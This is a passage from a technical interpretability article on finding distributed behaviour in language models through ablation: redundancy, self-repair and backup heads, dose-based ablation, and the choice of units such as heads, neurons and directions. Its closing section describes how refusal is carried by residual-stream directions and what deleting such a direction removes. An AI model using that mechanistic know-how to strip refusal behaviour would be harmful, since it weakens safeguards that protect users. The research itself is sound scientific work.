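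| | Loss from removing one carrier (nats) | Gain from restoring one carrier (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, one head | 4 | 4 |
| Case B, forty additive heads | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Case C, either of two heads | 0 | 4 |
| Two heads in an AND combination | 4 | 0 |
| Two heads in a chain | 4 | 4 |

Restoring heads one at a time finds both heads in case C with only 1,152 more runs per prompt. Mueller likewise recommends counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting its activity produces the behaviour. However, restoration misses AND combinations, and it shows only that a head can produce the behaviour, not that it normally does. If restoration finds two heads that removal missed, the next step is to remove them together.

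Chen and colleagues tested the two-way search on GPT-2 Small. They ran three existing search methods in both directions and labelled each edge AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration found it, and additive if both did. On the indirect object identification task, they then removed one or two edges of the same type leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little, and removing two additive edges did much more than removing one. Part of this pattern follows from the labelling itself, because an edge was labelled OR only if the removal search had not found it.

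Removing whole circuits was a more independent test. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks. Removing a circuit found by searching in both directions hurt performance noticeably more than removing one found by ablation alone. Searching in both directions also made repeated runs more consistent. For 1,000-edge circuits on indirect object identification, it reduced the average difference between two runs by about 22 edges with ACDC and by about 90 with a method that learns which edges to keep.

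The two-way circuits were mostly no better at reproducing the behaviour on their own, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their approach is superior. But their theory predicts this result, because reproducing an OR combination requires only one of its inputs. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still leave out half the components responsible for it.

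The labels are less reliable than the circuits. If the removal search keeps more edges than the restoration search, some additive edges will appear only in the removal circuit and be mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits about the same size, which gave fewer apparent errors. But equal sizes force the number of AND labels to match the number of OR labels, and a real model may have far more edges of one type than the other.

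With that caveat, the OR combinations make sense because nearly all of them joined heads that do the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-Inhibition head. AND combinations usually joined heads with different jobs. Additive combinations contributed the most to the output, so GPT-2 Small seems to have redundancy, but redundancy is probably not the main way the model does this task.

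### Four heads in a small retrieval model

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports ablations of the same heads, both individually and together, in a model with 51 million parameters and 128 heads. The model trained on short stories and on a retrieval task, in which it had to recall a secret code stated earlier in a passage, with other text in between. Before any ablation, four heads in the first layer stood out because their outputs became much more varied while the model was learning the task. The table gives results on 2,000 test questions after 4,000 training steps.

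| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy | Accuracy lost | Loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | −0.004 | 1.802 |
| A random set | 0.831 | 0.012 | 1.754 |
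| All sixteen heads | 0.129 | 0.714 | 3.963 |

The accuracy losses from removing the four heads one at a time add up to 0.366, so almost half of the joint loss of 0.692 appears only when the heads are removed together. A head-by-head search with a threshold of 0.25 would have found no responsible head, even though removing these four eliminates 82% of the model's accuracy. Removing other heads from the same layer barely reduced accuracy.

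The paper concludes that the full effect requires removing all four heads, but it reports no results for removing only two or three of them. Removing head 3 alone had no larger effect than removing the random set. Heads 14 and 15 might account for nearly all of the joint effect.

It is also unclear whether the heads substitute for one another. The measure is accuracy, which can stay the same despite several small losses, so four heads with purely additive contributions could produce the same pattern. The logit differences from these runs would show which explanation is right.

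The study includes six copies of this model, each trained from a different random starting point. In a second copy, the four heads whose outputs became most varied were in the last two layers. Its accuracy was 0.526 at the checkpoint used for ablation. Removing those four heads lowered accuracy by 0.25, while removing random heads from the same two layers lowered it by 0.01. Removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 from its first layer, the positions that mattered in the first copy, lowered accuracy by 0.28. In the first copy, removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy by only 0.02 at the same checkpoint as in the table. The paper concludes that the second copy spreads the same task over early and late layers.

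That conclusion needs at least two more experiments. The first is to remove the early and late groups together. If they work in parallel, accuracy should fall well below 0.25. If they form a chain, removing either group breaks it, so removing both should lower accuracy only slightly more than removing one.

The second is to remove other sets of four heads from the first layer. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect separately trained copies to use the same four positions, and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from sixteen. It seems more likely that many first-layer heads matter in the second copy, or that removing any four of them damages it generally.

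### Two groups of heads in Pythia 1B

Xu found a more convincing interaction in Pythia 1B on indirect object identification. The model gave the right name on 90.4% of prompts, with an average logit difference of 4.00. Removing five name-mover heads, which attend to the right name, raised accuracy by 7 points, while removing five S-Inhibition heads lowered it by 33. If these effects were additive, removing all ten heads would lower accuracy by about 26 points. Accuracy instead fell by 53 points, and the logit difference fell to −0.47, so the model now favoured the wrong name by about 1.6 to 1.

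Removing the name movers raised accuracy by 7 points while the S-Inhibition heads were intact, but lowered it by about 20 points once the S-Inhibition heads had been removed. The shape of the accuracy scale can't easily explain this reversal, because if the two groups' contributions were additive, removing the name movers should push accuracy in the same direction both times. The 7-point gain may be partly chance, since removing random sets of heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

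Xu does not report a control that removes ten random heads together. Removing five random heads from the S-Inhibition layers caused an average drop of 4.4 points, so removing ten random heads would be unlikely to cause a drop of 53.

The early heads, which attend to the previous token, and the ten late heads look more like a chain than the redundant pathways Xu describes. Removing the early heads alone lowered the score by 82 points, and removing the late heads with the early ones still in place lowered it by 53, so neither group can do the task properly without the other. There seems to be partial redundancy between the two late groups.

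### The cost of testing every combination

In both experiments, the researcher already had a short list of groups to remove. Without such a list, the number of combinations to test grows very quickly with group size. The table shows this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. The last column gives the significance cutoff after Bonferroni correction.

| Heads removed at once | Possible sets | Runs on 100 prompts | Cutoff (standard errors) |
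|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 14,400 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 10,296 | about 1 million | 4.6 |
| 3 | 487,344 | about 49 million | 5.3 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | about 1.7 billion | 5.9 |

The statistical penalty is modest, even for sets of four, so the main obstacle is the number of runs. A million short runs is manageable for a model as small as GPT-2 Small, so testing every pair is probably worthwhile before anyone describes one of its behaviours as distributed. Testing every set of four would take more runs than most researchers can manage, and there are about 2 × 10⁴³ sets across all sizes.

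### Choosing which groups to remove

**Grouping by attention pattern** takes the least compute of the options, at one run per prompt. The researcher finds all the heads that attend to a relevant word and removes them together. The method requires a correct guess about how the model does the task, and it can put heads with opposite effects in the same group.

Xu found this problem in prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them. In Pythia 1B, removing five heads that attended to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token, and removing any of the five alone also improved accuracy. In OLMo 1B, five heads chosen the same way had mixed effects. Removing three of them individually lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points, removing another raised it by 13, and removing the fifth made almost no difference. Effects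 like these can cancel in a joint ablation, so the individual effects are worth recording too.

**Removing random halves** requires no guess about the mechanism. A single fixed split can fail in case C, because the two heads may be in different halves. A random half contains both heads about a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten random halves contains both is about 94%.

Once the researcher finds a half of the heads whose removal stops the behaviour, they put those heads back one at a time. If the behaviour returns, they take that head out again. At the end, only the two responsible heads are still missing. This takes about 600 runs per prompt, compared with 662,976 for testing every pair among 1,152 heads. The replacement values have to come from closely matched prompts, as with the random subsets used to check attribution patching.

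In a **minimal-set search**, researchers look for a small group of components that can replace one another. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, look for the smallest set of heads from which any K, added to the rest of the model, restore enough of its performance. For Gemma-9B, they set K to 10. They first removed all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time and selected the quarter of layers that seemed to matter most. Then they switched off all the heads in those layers and restored random subsets, starting with half the heads. If the worst of ten subsets failed to restore performance, they discarded its heads. Otherwise they halved the subset size and tried again.

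This suits OR combinations but can fail badly on AND combinations. A subset that contains only one of two necessary heads restores nothing, so the search may discard that head. Chowdhary and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's final-layer vectors to separate correct from incorrect examples. This measure is indirect, because it tests whether the information is present but not whether the model uses it. Different trials selected somewhat different heads, and the researchers suggest that each task may have several equivalent circuits.

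**Learned gates** adjust all the heads at once. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trains only the gates to help the model predict the right text. The training then continues in two separate versions, one that slightly pushes the gates open and one that slightly pushes them closed. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open when pushed closed, interferes if its gate stays closed when pushed open, and is irrelevant if its gate follows the push in both versions. Because there is only one number to learn per head, the training takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

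In case C, pressure to close the gates should shut one head's gate and leave the other's open, and chance may decide which. Ten training runs from random starting points would then nearly always leave each head's gate open at least once, but neither gate open every time. Nam and colleagues found a similar pattern in four Llama 3 models. On a set of grammar tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads helped in at least one of ten runs, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. On maths problems, between 18% and 38% helped in all ten. They conclude that the models contain several overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for the task.

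Unstable training could produce a similar pattern, though. A head with a one-in-six chance of being picked in each run has an 84% chance of being picked at least once in ten runs. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could take two runs that kept different heads, check that each set is enough on its own, and then remove both sets together. Closing a gate is a form of zero ablation, so it can exaggerate a head's importance.

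### When removing a group breaks the model

The more heads a researcher removes, the more likely the behaviour is to disappear only because the model no longer works. In the small retrieval model, removing all sixteen heads in the first layer left an accuracy of 0.129, barely lower than the 0.151 left by removing the four selected heads. But the model's loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 3.96 nats, so the probability it typically gave to the correct next word fell from about 18% to about 2%. Removing the selected four lowered that probability only to about 16%, roughly the same as removing four other heads. Because the task score alone can be misleading, a joint ablation should always include a measurement on unrelated text.

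Matched random controls help too, but they are hard to interpret in the first layers. Xu tested whether OLMo 1B could continue sequences such as the days of the week. Removing five selected heads, all in the first layer, lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Most of the damage was therefore not specific to the selected heads. The control also has to remove as many components as the whole group, since two random sets that are harmless separately may do damage together.

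For an OR combination, the most direct control is to put one head back. In case C, restoring either head brings back the full 4 nats, which would not happen if removing both had broken the model. In an additive group, each head should bring back its own share. In an AND combination, restoring one head brings back nothing, so the researcher has to use unrelated text and random controls to rule out general damage.

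## Testing whether other components make up for the one removed

A joint ablation reveals redundancy only if the researcher removes the right group of components. But the researcher can also detect compensation by removing a single head, because performance then drops by less than the head was contributing. This requires measuring the head's contribution without ablating it.

### Direct and total effects

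A component's direct effect is what it writes towards the answer. To compute a token's logit, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length (the layer normalisation step) and takes the dot product with a vector belonging to that token. Since the final vector is a sum of component outputs, each component has its own share of the logit:

direct effect = (component's output ÷ scale) · vector for the right answer

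For a logit difference, the researcher first subtracts the wrong answer's vector from the right answer's. One ordinary run gives the direct effect of every head.

The total effect is what the output loses when the researcher ablates the component, so it is the number that an ablation search records. It includes any damage to later components that read the head's output, and one might therefore expect it to be at least as large as the direct effect. Often it is smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as:

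self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the right answer's logit. Ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A search with a threshold of 0.3 would miss this head despite its direct effect of 0.5.

The repair figure is the compensation minus any damage that removing the head does to later components. A repair of zero can therefore mean that the two cancelled out.

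### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first found self-repair in the circuit for indirect object identification, which others have since used as a reference. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* by working backwards from the output using path patching. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes, so that other attention heads do not respond to the change.

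The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some early heads detect which name has appeared twice. S-Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes three name-mover heads attend less to that name. The name movers then copy the other name to the output. Two negative name movers lower the output score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers together, expecting the behaviour to fail. The logit difference, originally 3.56, fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found other heads now writing the right name. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers, though the cutoff of eight was their choice. In the intact model, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the subject of the sentence.

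Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured how the direct effects shift. The row for other components comes from subtraction.

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Other components | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
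| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers contributed 2.52, but the model lost only 0.28 when they were removed, so self-repair made up about 2.24. The backup heads account for only half of that. The rest came from the other heads, including the two negative name movers. Before the removal, the net effect of these other heads was against the right answer.

Even with the backups included, the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set left a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the original logit difference, so heads outside the circuit must also be able to support the behaviour.

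### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla

GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and Wang and colleagues suggested that this made the model able to compensate for missing heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout and found compensation in it too. Dropout may still contribute to compensation in GPT-2, but it isn't necessary for compensation to occur.

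Their model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two kinds of response to ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. The other response was in late MLP blocks, which lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model and lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the top answer's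 logit.

The size of the compensation was also quite predictable at some depths. At layer 23, a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP blocks reducing their opposing effect, and very little came from other attention layers taking over.

### Noise, normalisation and erasure

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of chosen tasks. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of The Pile, its training data, and they repeated the measurements on several other models. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablation improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely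 to have one clear explanation.

Part of it comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other later component responds, then:

new logit = (old scale ÷ new scale) × (old logit − head's direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio of the scales is 1.02. Removing the head gives a new logit of 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale repairs 0.29 of the loss.

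Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They also describe it as up to 30% of the self-repair, but the two percentages are the same only if self-repair restores the head's entire direct effect.

Normalisation can hide a head that adds a little to a large logit, but it is much less likely to hide a head's effect on the logit difference between two answers. When one head contributes the whole difference, as with the 4 nats in case A, removing it leaves zero, which rescaling doesn't change.

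The other source of compensation they identified is a small number of neurons that erase earlier signals. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

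### Ablation as a dose

A complete ablation compares the model only with and without the attention head. In that comparison, a backup component that becomes active after the removal can look the same as a component that was already counteracting the head and now does so less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of the intervention in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that most of what researchers have called self-repair is counteraction that was already present.

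They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. For a given neuron, let m be the midpoint between its activity on the two statements, and let Δ be its activity on the partner minus its activity on the statement shown. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose:

dose = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

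A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the information about whether the statement is true, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner.

On this scale, ordinary ablations give uneven doses. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, twice as far in the wrong direction as a full swap. Zeroing it on the false statement gives +2, which strengthens the correct signal. If the prompts are balanced, mean ablation sets the neuron to about 2, for a dose of about 0, but the average rarely matches the midpoint of each pair. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation of one name mover gave a dose outside the range −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs.

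Ahmad and colleagues first identified a "core" of one or two neurons in each model that supported the verdict. They then changed the dose to the core and measured the contribution of later directions, most of them single neurons. They defined a direction's contribution as the fall in the margin between the right and wrong verdicts when they gave that direction its value from the partner statement. For doses between −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

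contribution = baseline + slope × dose

One neuron in Mistral has a baseline of about −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the intact model it lowers the margin by 0.79. When the core's signal is removed, it lowers the margin by 0.39, and when the signal is reversed, its contribution is about zero. A study that ablated the core would record this neuron as compensating, although its push against the right answer had only weakened.

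Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, of which 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. They call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. We can infer little about neurons in general from these proportions, because the researchers had picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

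Changing one neuron in Llama, or two in each of the other models, removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the verdict margin. Ahmad and colleagues write that these core neurons carry this share, but they measured it at a dose of −1, which removes each neuron's push towards the right answer and adds a push towards the wrong one. If the margin changes linearly with the dose, removing the signal alone would reduce the margin by about half as much, or 26% to 28%. That would still be a large effect for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands, and a surprising one for anyone who assumes that such a judgement must be spread across a network.

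### Standing opposition or backups that switch on

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the circuit from Wang and colleagues, using two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten heads in the circuit that come after them, seven followed the straight-line law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five of the seven backup heads they could test also responded, but their slopes add up to only −0.31, and the other two did not measurably respond.

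Good evidence supports the claim that compensation is gradual. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the average loss from also ablating a backup head rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. They describe the backup heads as dormant, but the heads seem to be active even before the name movers' output is reduced, because the average loss from ablating one is already well above zero.

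Opposition between components also seems common in models that haven't been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, and the correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. But they did not find this in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

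The claim that the compensating components were *opposing* the answer is weaker. A negative slope means only that a component contributes more as the core contributes less. The backup heads in GPT-2 already had a direct effect of +0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they were supporting the answer. One of the "counterweights" in Mistral also raises the margin, by about 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30 when the core's signal is gone. A component that contributes partially in the intact model and more without the core's signal is close to what people usually mean by a backup.

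The straight-line fit also has limits. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a curve fits the intermediate doses better, that the response levels off beyond a dose of −1, and that they cannot rule out components that are inactive until an ablation. Their lines also describe averages over hundreds of pairs, which could rise smoothly even if a backup switched on abruptly at a different dose on each prompt. Plotting individual prompts would help show whether this happens.

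The distinction matters for a null result because it changes which components are responsible for the behaviour. In each of two invented models, a head contributes 4 nats, and removing it causes a loss of 0.3 nats.

| | Backup: intact | Backup: head removed | Opponent: intact | Opponent: head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head (nats) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Component that responds (nats) | 0 | 3.7 | −3.7 | 0 |
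| All other components (nats) | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Logit difference (nats) | 4 | 3.7 | 4 | 3.7 |

The head has the same direct effect, total effect and self-repair in both models. With a backup, the head normally produces the whole behaviour, as in case A, and the search misses it. With an opponent, the head's net contribution really is small, and the researcher still has to find the source of the other 3.7 nats. In GPT-2 Small, both seem to happen at once.

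### Running the tests

**Comparing direct and total effects** takes the least compute of these tests, because the search has already measured the total effects and the direct effects need only one more run per prompt. A head with a large direct effect and a small total effect is a strong sign of self-repair, in which case the null result is no evidence that the behaviour is distributed. In case B, forty heads would each have direct and total effects of about 0.1 nats if they write to the output themselves. If the measurements match this prediction and no head has a large direct effect, it becomes less likely that self-repair is hiding a concentrated source.

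Compensation is still possible when measures of direct effects, such as output attribution, show none. These measures miss early heads that work through later ones, so they can't reveal compensation for the loss of those heads. In case C, they would also miss the two interchangeable heads if both feed a later component that writes the answer. Restoring heads one at a time in a corrupted run can still find those two.

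The researcher ablates the head again while holding later components at their outputs from the intact run. Fixing all of them, including the normalisation scale, just gives the head's direct effect again. Fixing one group at a time is more informative. If fixing only the scale increases the loss, normalisation was masking part of the ablation's effect, and if fixing a set of heads increases it, those heads were compensating.

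Gong and colleagues ran this test on the eight backup heads. With the name movers removed, holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, perhaps because other components compensated. Doing the same with a random set of eight heads lowered the logit difference by 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so this test needs several control sets.

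Partial ablation can reveal a head that complete ablation misses. Suppose a head contributes 4 nats directly, but removing it raises the loss by only 0.3 nats. If other components compensate in proportion, halving the head's output raises the loss by about 0.15 nats. But if a backup stays inactive until the head has lost more than half its strength, halving the output raises the loss by 2 nats, far above the search's threshold. A loss that rises and then falls as the ablation gets stronger is good evidence that a backup is switching on.

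Gong and colleagues found no such pattern in the name movers. Removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their output caused drops of 0.08, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.23. When the drop grows steadily like this, partial ablation won't make the search succeed. The steady growth also doesn't show whether the responding component is a gradual backup or an opponent. To tell them apart, the researcher has to check the sign of that component's contribution in the intact model. With matched pairs of prompts, the researcher can use doses between +1 and −1, which keep the head's activity closer to its normal values.

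**Repeating the search with the first-found heads removed can reveal their backups.** Gong and colleagues measure every other head's effect with and without the first-found heads, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows when those heads are removed. On the GPT-2 circuit, this ranking separated the documented backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single-head effects. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUROC of only about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads first. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

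The ranking was much less accurate elsewhere. In twelve further tests covering four kinds of head, it agreed with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Each candidate must therefore be checked separately, either by holding it fixed or by removing it together with the first heads.

After a null result, the search has identified no heads to remove, so the researcher has to start with those that have the largest direct effects. If removing them raises another head's effect from near zero to well above the threshold, the behaviour has a backup, and the search missed it by removing one head at a time. If a head's effect was negative and moves towards zero, that head was suppressing the behaviour, and the search for the main source has to continue. If no head's effect changes much but performance drops when the researcher holds the MLP outputs fixed,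 the compensation comes from MLP neurons, which a search over attention heads does not test.

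## Searching again in neurons, directions and parameters

A search over attention heads can also fail because heads are the wrong unit. Whether a behaviour is distributed depends on the units chosen, and a computation spread across many heads may be concentrated in a few neurons, directions or parameters.

Suppose the forty heads in case B, which contribute 0.1 nats each, all write along the same direction in the residual stream. Call it d, a vector of length 1. A researcher can delete this direction by subtracting the part of the stream's vector x that lies along it:

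x′ = x − (x · d)d

The forty heads together bring x · d to 4, which contributes 4 nats if each unit of length along d contributes 1 nat. Because the behaviour is spread over forty heads but concentrated in one direction, removing one head leaves 3.9 nats, while deleting the direction after the last head has written to it removes all 4.

A change of units can also do the opposite. Suppose the logit difference equals the activity of neuron 1, which is 4, while neuron 2 is at 0. A researcher who rotates the axes by 45 degrees gets two new units:

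a = (n₁ + n₂) / √2 and b = (n₁ − n₂) / √2

Both a and b are about 2.83. Since n₁ = (a + b) / √2, removing either one has an effect of 2 nats, so one responsible neuron now looks like two equal contributors. In forty dimensions, a suitable rotation gives forty units with effects of 0.1 nats each. This is the same list of effects as in case B, although one neuron is still responsible for the whole effect.

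Some axes are better than others, though. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' axes a role in the computation that rotated axes lack. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, because later components can read any direction from it.

| Unit | What a search can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | A head that moves the deciding information between tokens | Anything the MLP blocks compute, and signals that many heads write together |
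| MLP neuron | A neuron that computes a key step at one token | Attention, and behaviours that need many neurons |
| Direction | A signal that many components write together | Which components wrote the signal |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A direction that nobody thought to look for | Whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce |
| Parameter subcomponent | A piece of the weights that spans several heads | Whatever the decomposition leaves out |

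### When one head is really seven

Even a count of heads depends on what a researcher counts as one head. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads from each model, most important first, until it had lost 80% of its performance. The table gives the number of heads removed, from the smallest model to the largest.

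| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts known to all three models in the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do induction. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight removals on facts rather than one. Venkatesh concludes that the design of the attention layers is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is.

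The comparison in the table is less clear than it looks, because six or seven query heads share each set of keys and values in these Qwen models, and Venkatesh writes that ablating one shared head disrupts all of them. If every removal worked this way, six removals on the induction task could have disabled 36 query heads in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B model, more than the 22 and 28 removed from Pythia. A single removal on indirect object identification would have disabled six or seven, compared with two to five in Pythia. Only the difference on facts would clearly remain.

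In the two larger Qwen models, the dominant head for both names and facts is also in the first layer, where ablations often damage many abilities at once. The 1.5B model has only two sets of keys and values per layer, so one removal could take out half of that layer's attention. Venkatesh's control was a random head from a middle layer, which cannot rule out general damage. The Qwen models also started with only a small preference for the right name, between 0.39 and 1.37 nats, so a little damage would be enough to eliminate it. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training, and that separating the causes would require matched models.

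The choice of prompts also mattered. Breaking Pythia 6.9B's recall took 93 removals on 84 facts that all three Pythia models could recall, but only four on the 357 facts that Pythia 6.9B could recall. A null result from one model and one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to results from other models or prompts.

### Neurons that researchers can read

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and for several years many researchers searched over learned features instead of neurons. In late 2026, several studies challenged that view.

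In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job.

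*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In about 1% or less of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

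A behaviour can depend on many neurons even if researchers can describe each one, so these results do not imply that a behaviour depends on only a few. Case B, for example, could consist of forty neurons with clear functions. Shone and Dunlap found something close to this for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

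Measurements of sparsity can also mislead, because a small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything the model needs to predict the next token, so a single behaviour may need far fewer.

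An ablation search probably benefits mainly from a better list of candidates. A researcher can't test every combination of several hundred thousand neurons, but could select those whose descriptions fit the behaviour and remove them together. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in finetuned models with the same neurons in the original models to find those responsible for behaviours learned in finetuning. Sometimes one or two neurons have a large effect, like the core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found for true-or-false judgements.

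Neurons are not the best unit in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, the directions along which activity varied most gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons. This result may not apply to newer designs. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, another early image model, with later architectural improvements, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

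### Directions and the case of refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream was necessary and sufficient for chat models to refuse requests. This finding made refusal a leading example of a complex behaviour with a simple location.

Later work has complicated this result. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some contained harmful requests, while others contained incomplete questions or requests beyond the model's abilities. Each direction was the model's average activity on prompts it should decline minus its average activity on harmless ones.

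In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If a signal lies along one direction, deleting another direction at cosine c leaves this share of it:

remaining signal = 1 − c²

At similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, 84% to 64% of the signal remains, so a model should still be able to decline an incomplete question after losing the direction for harmful requests.

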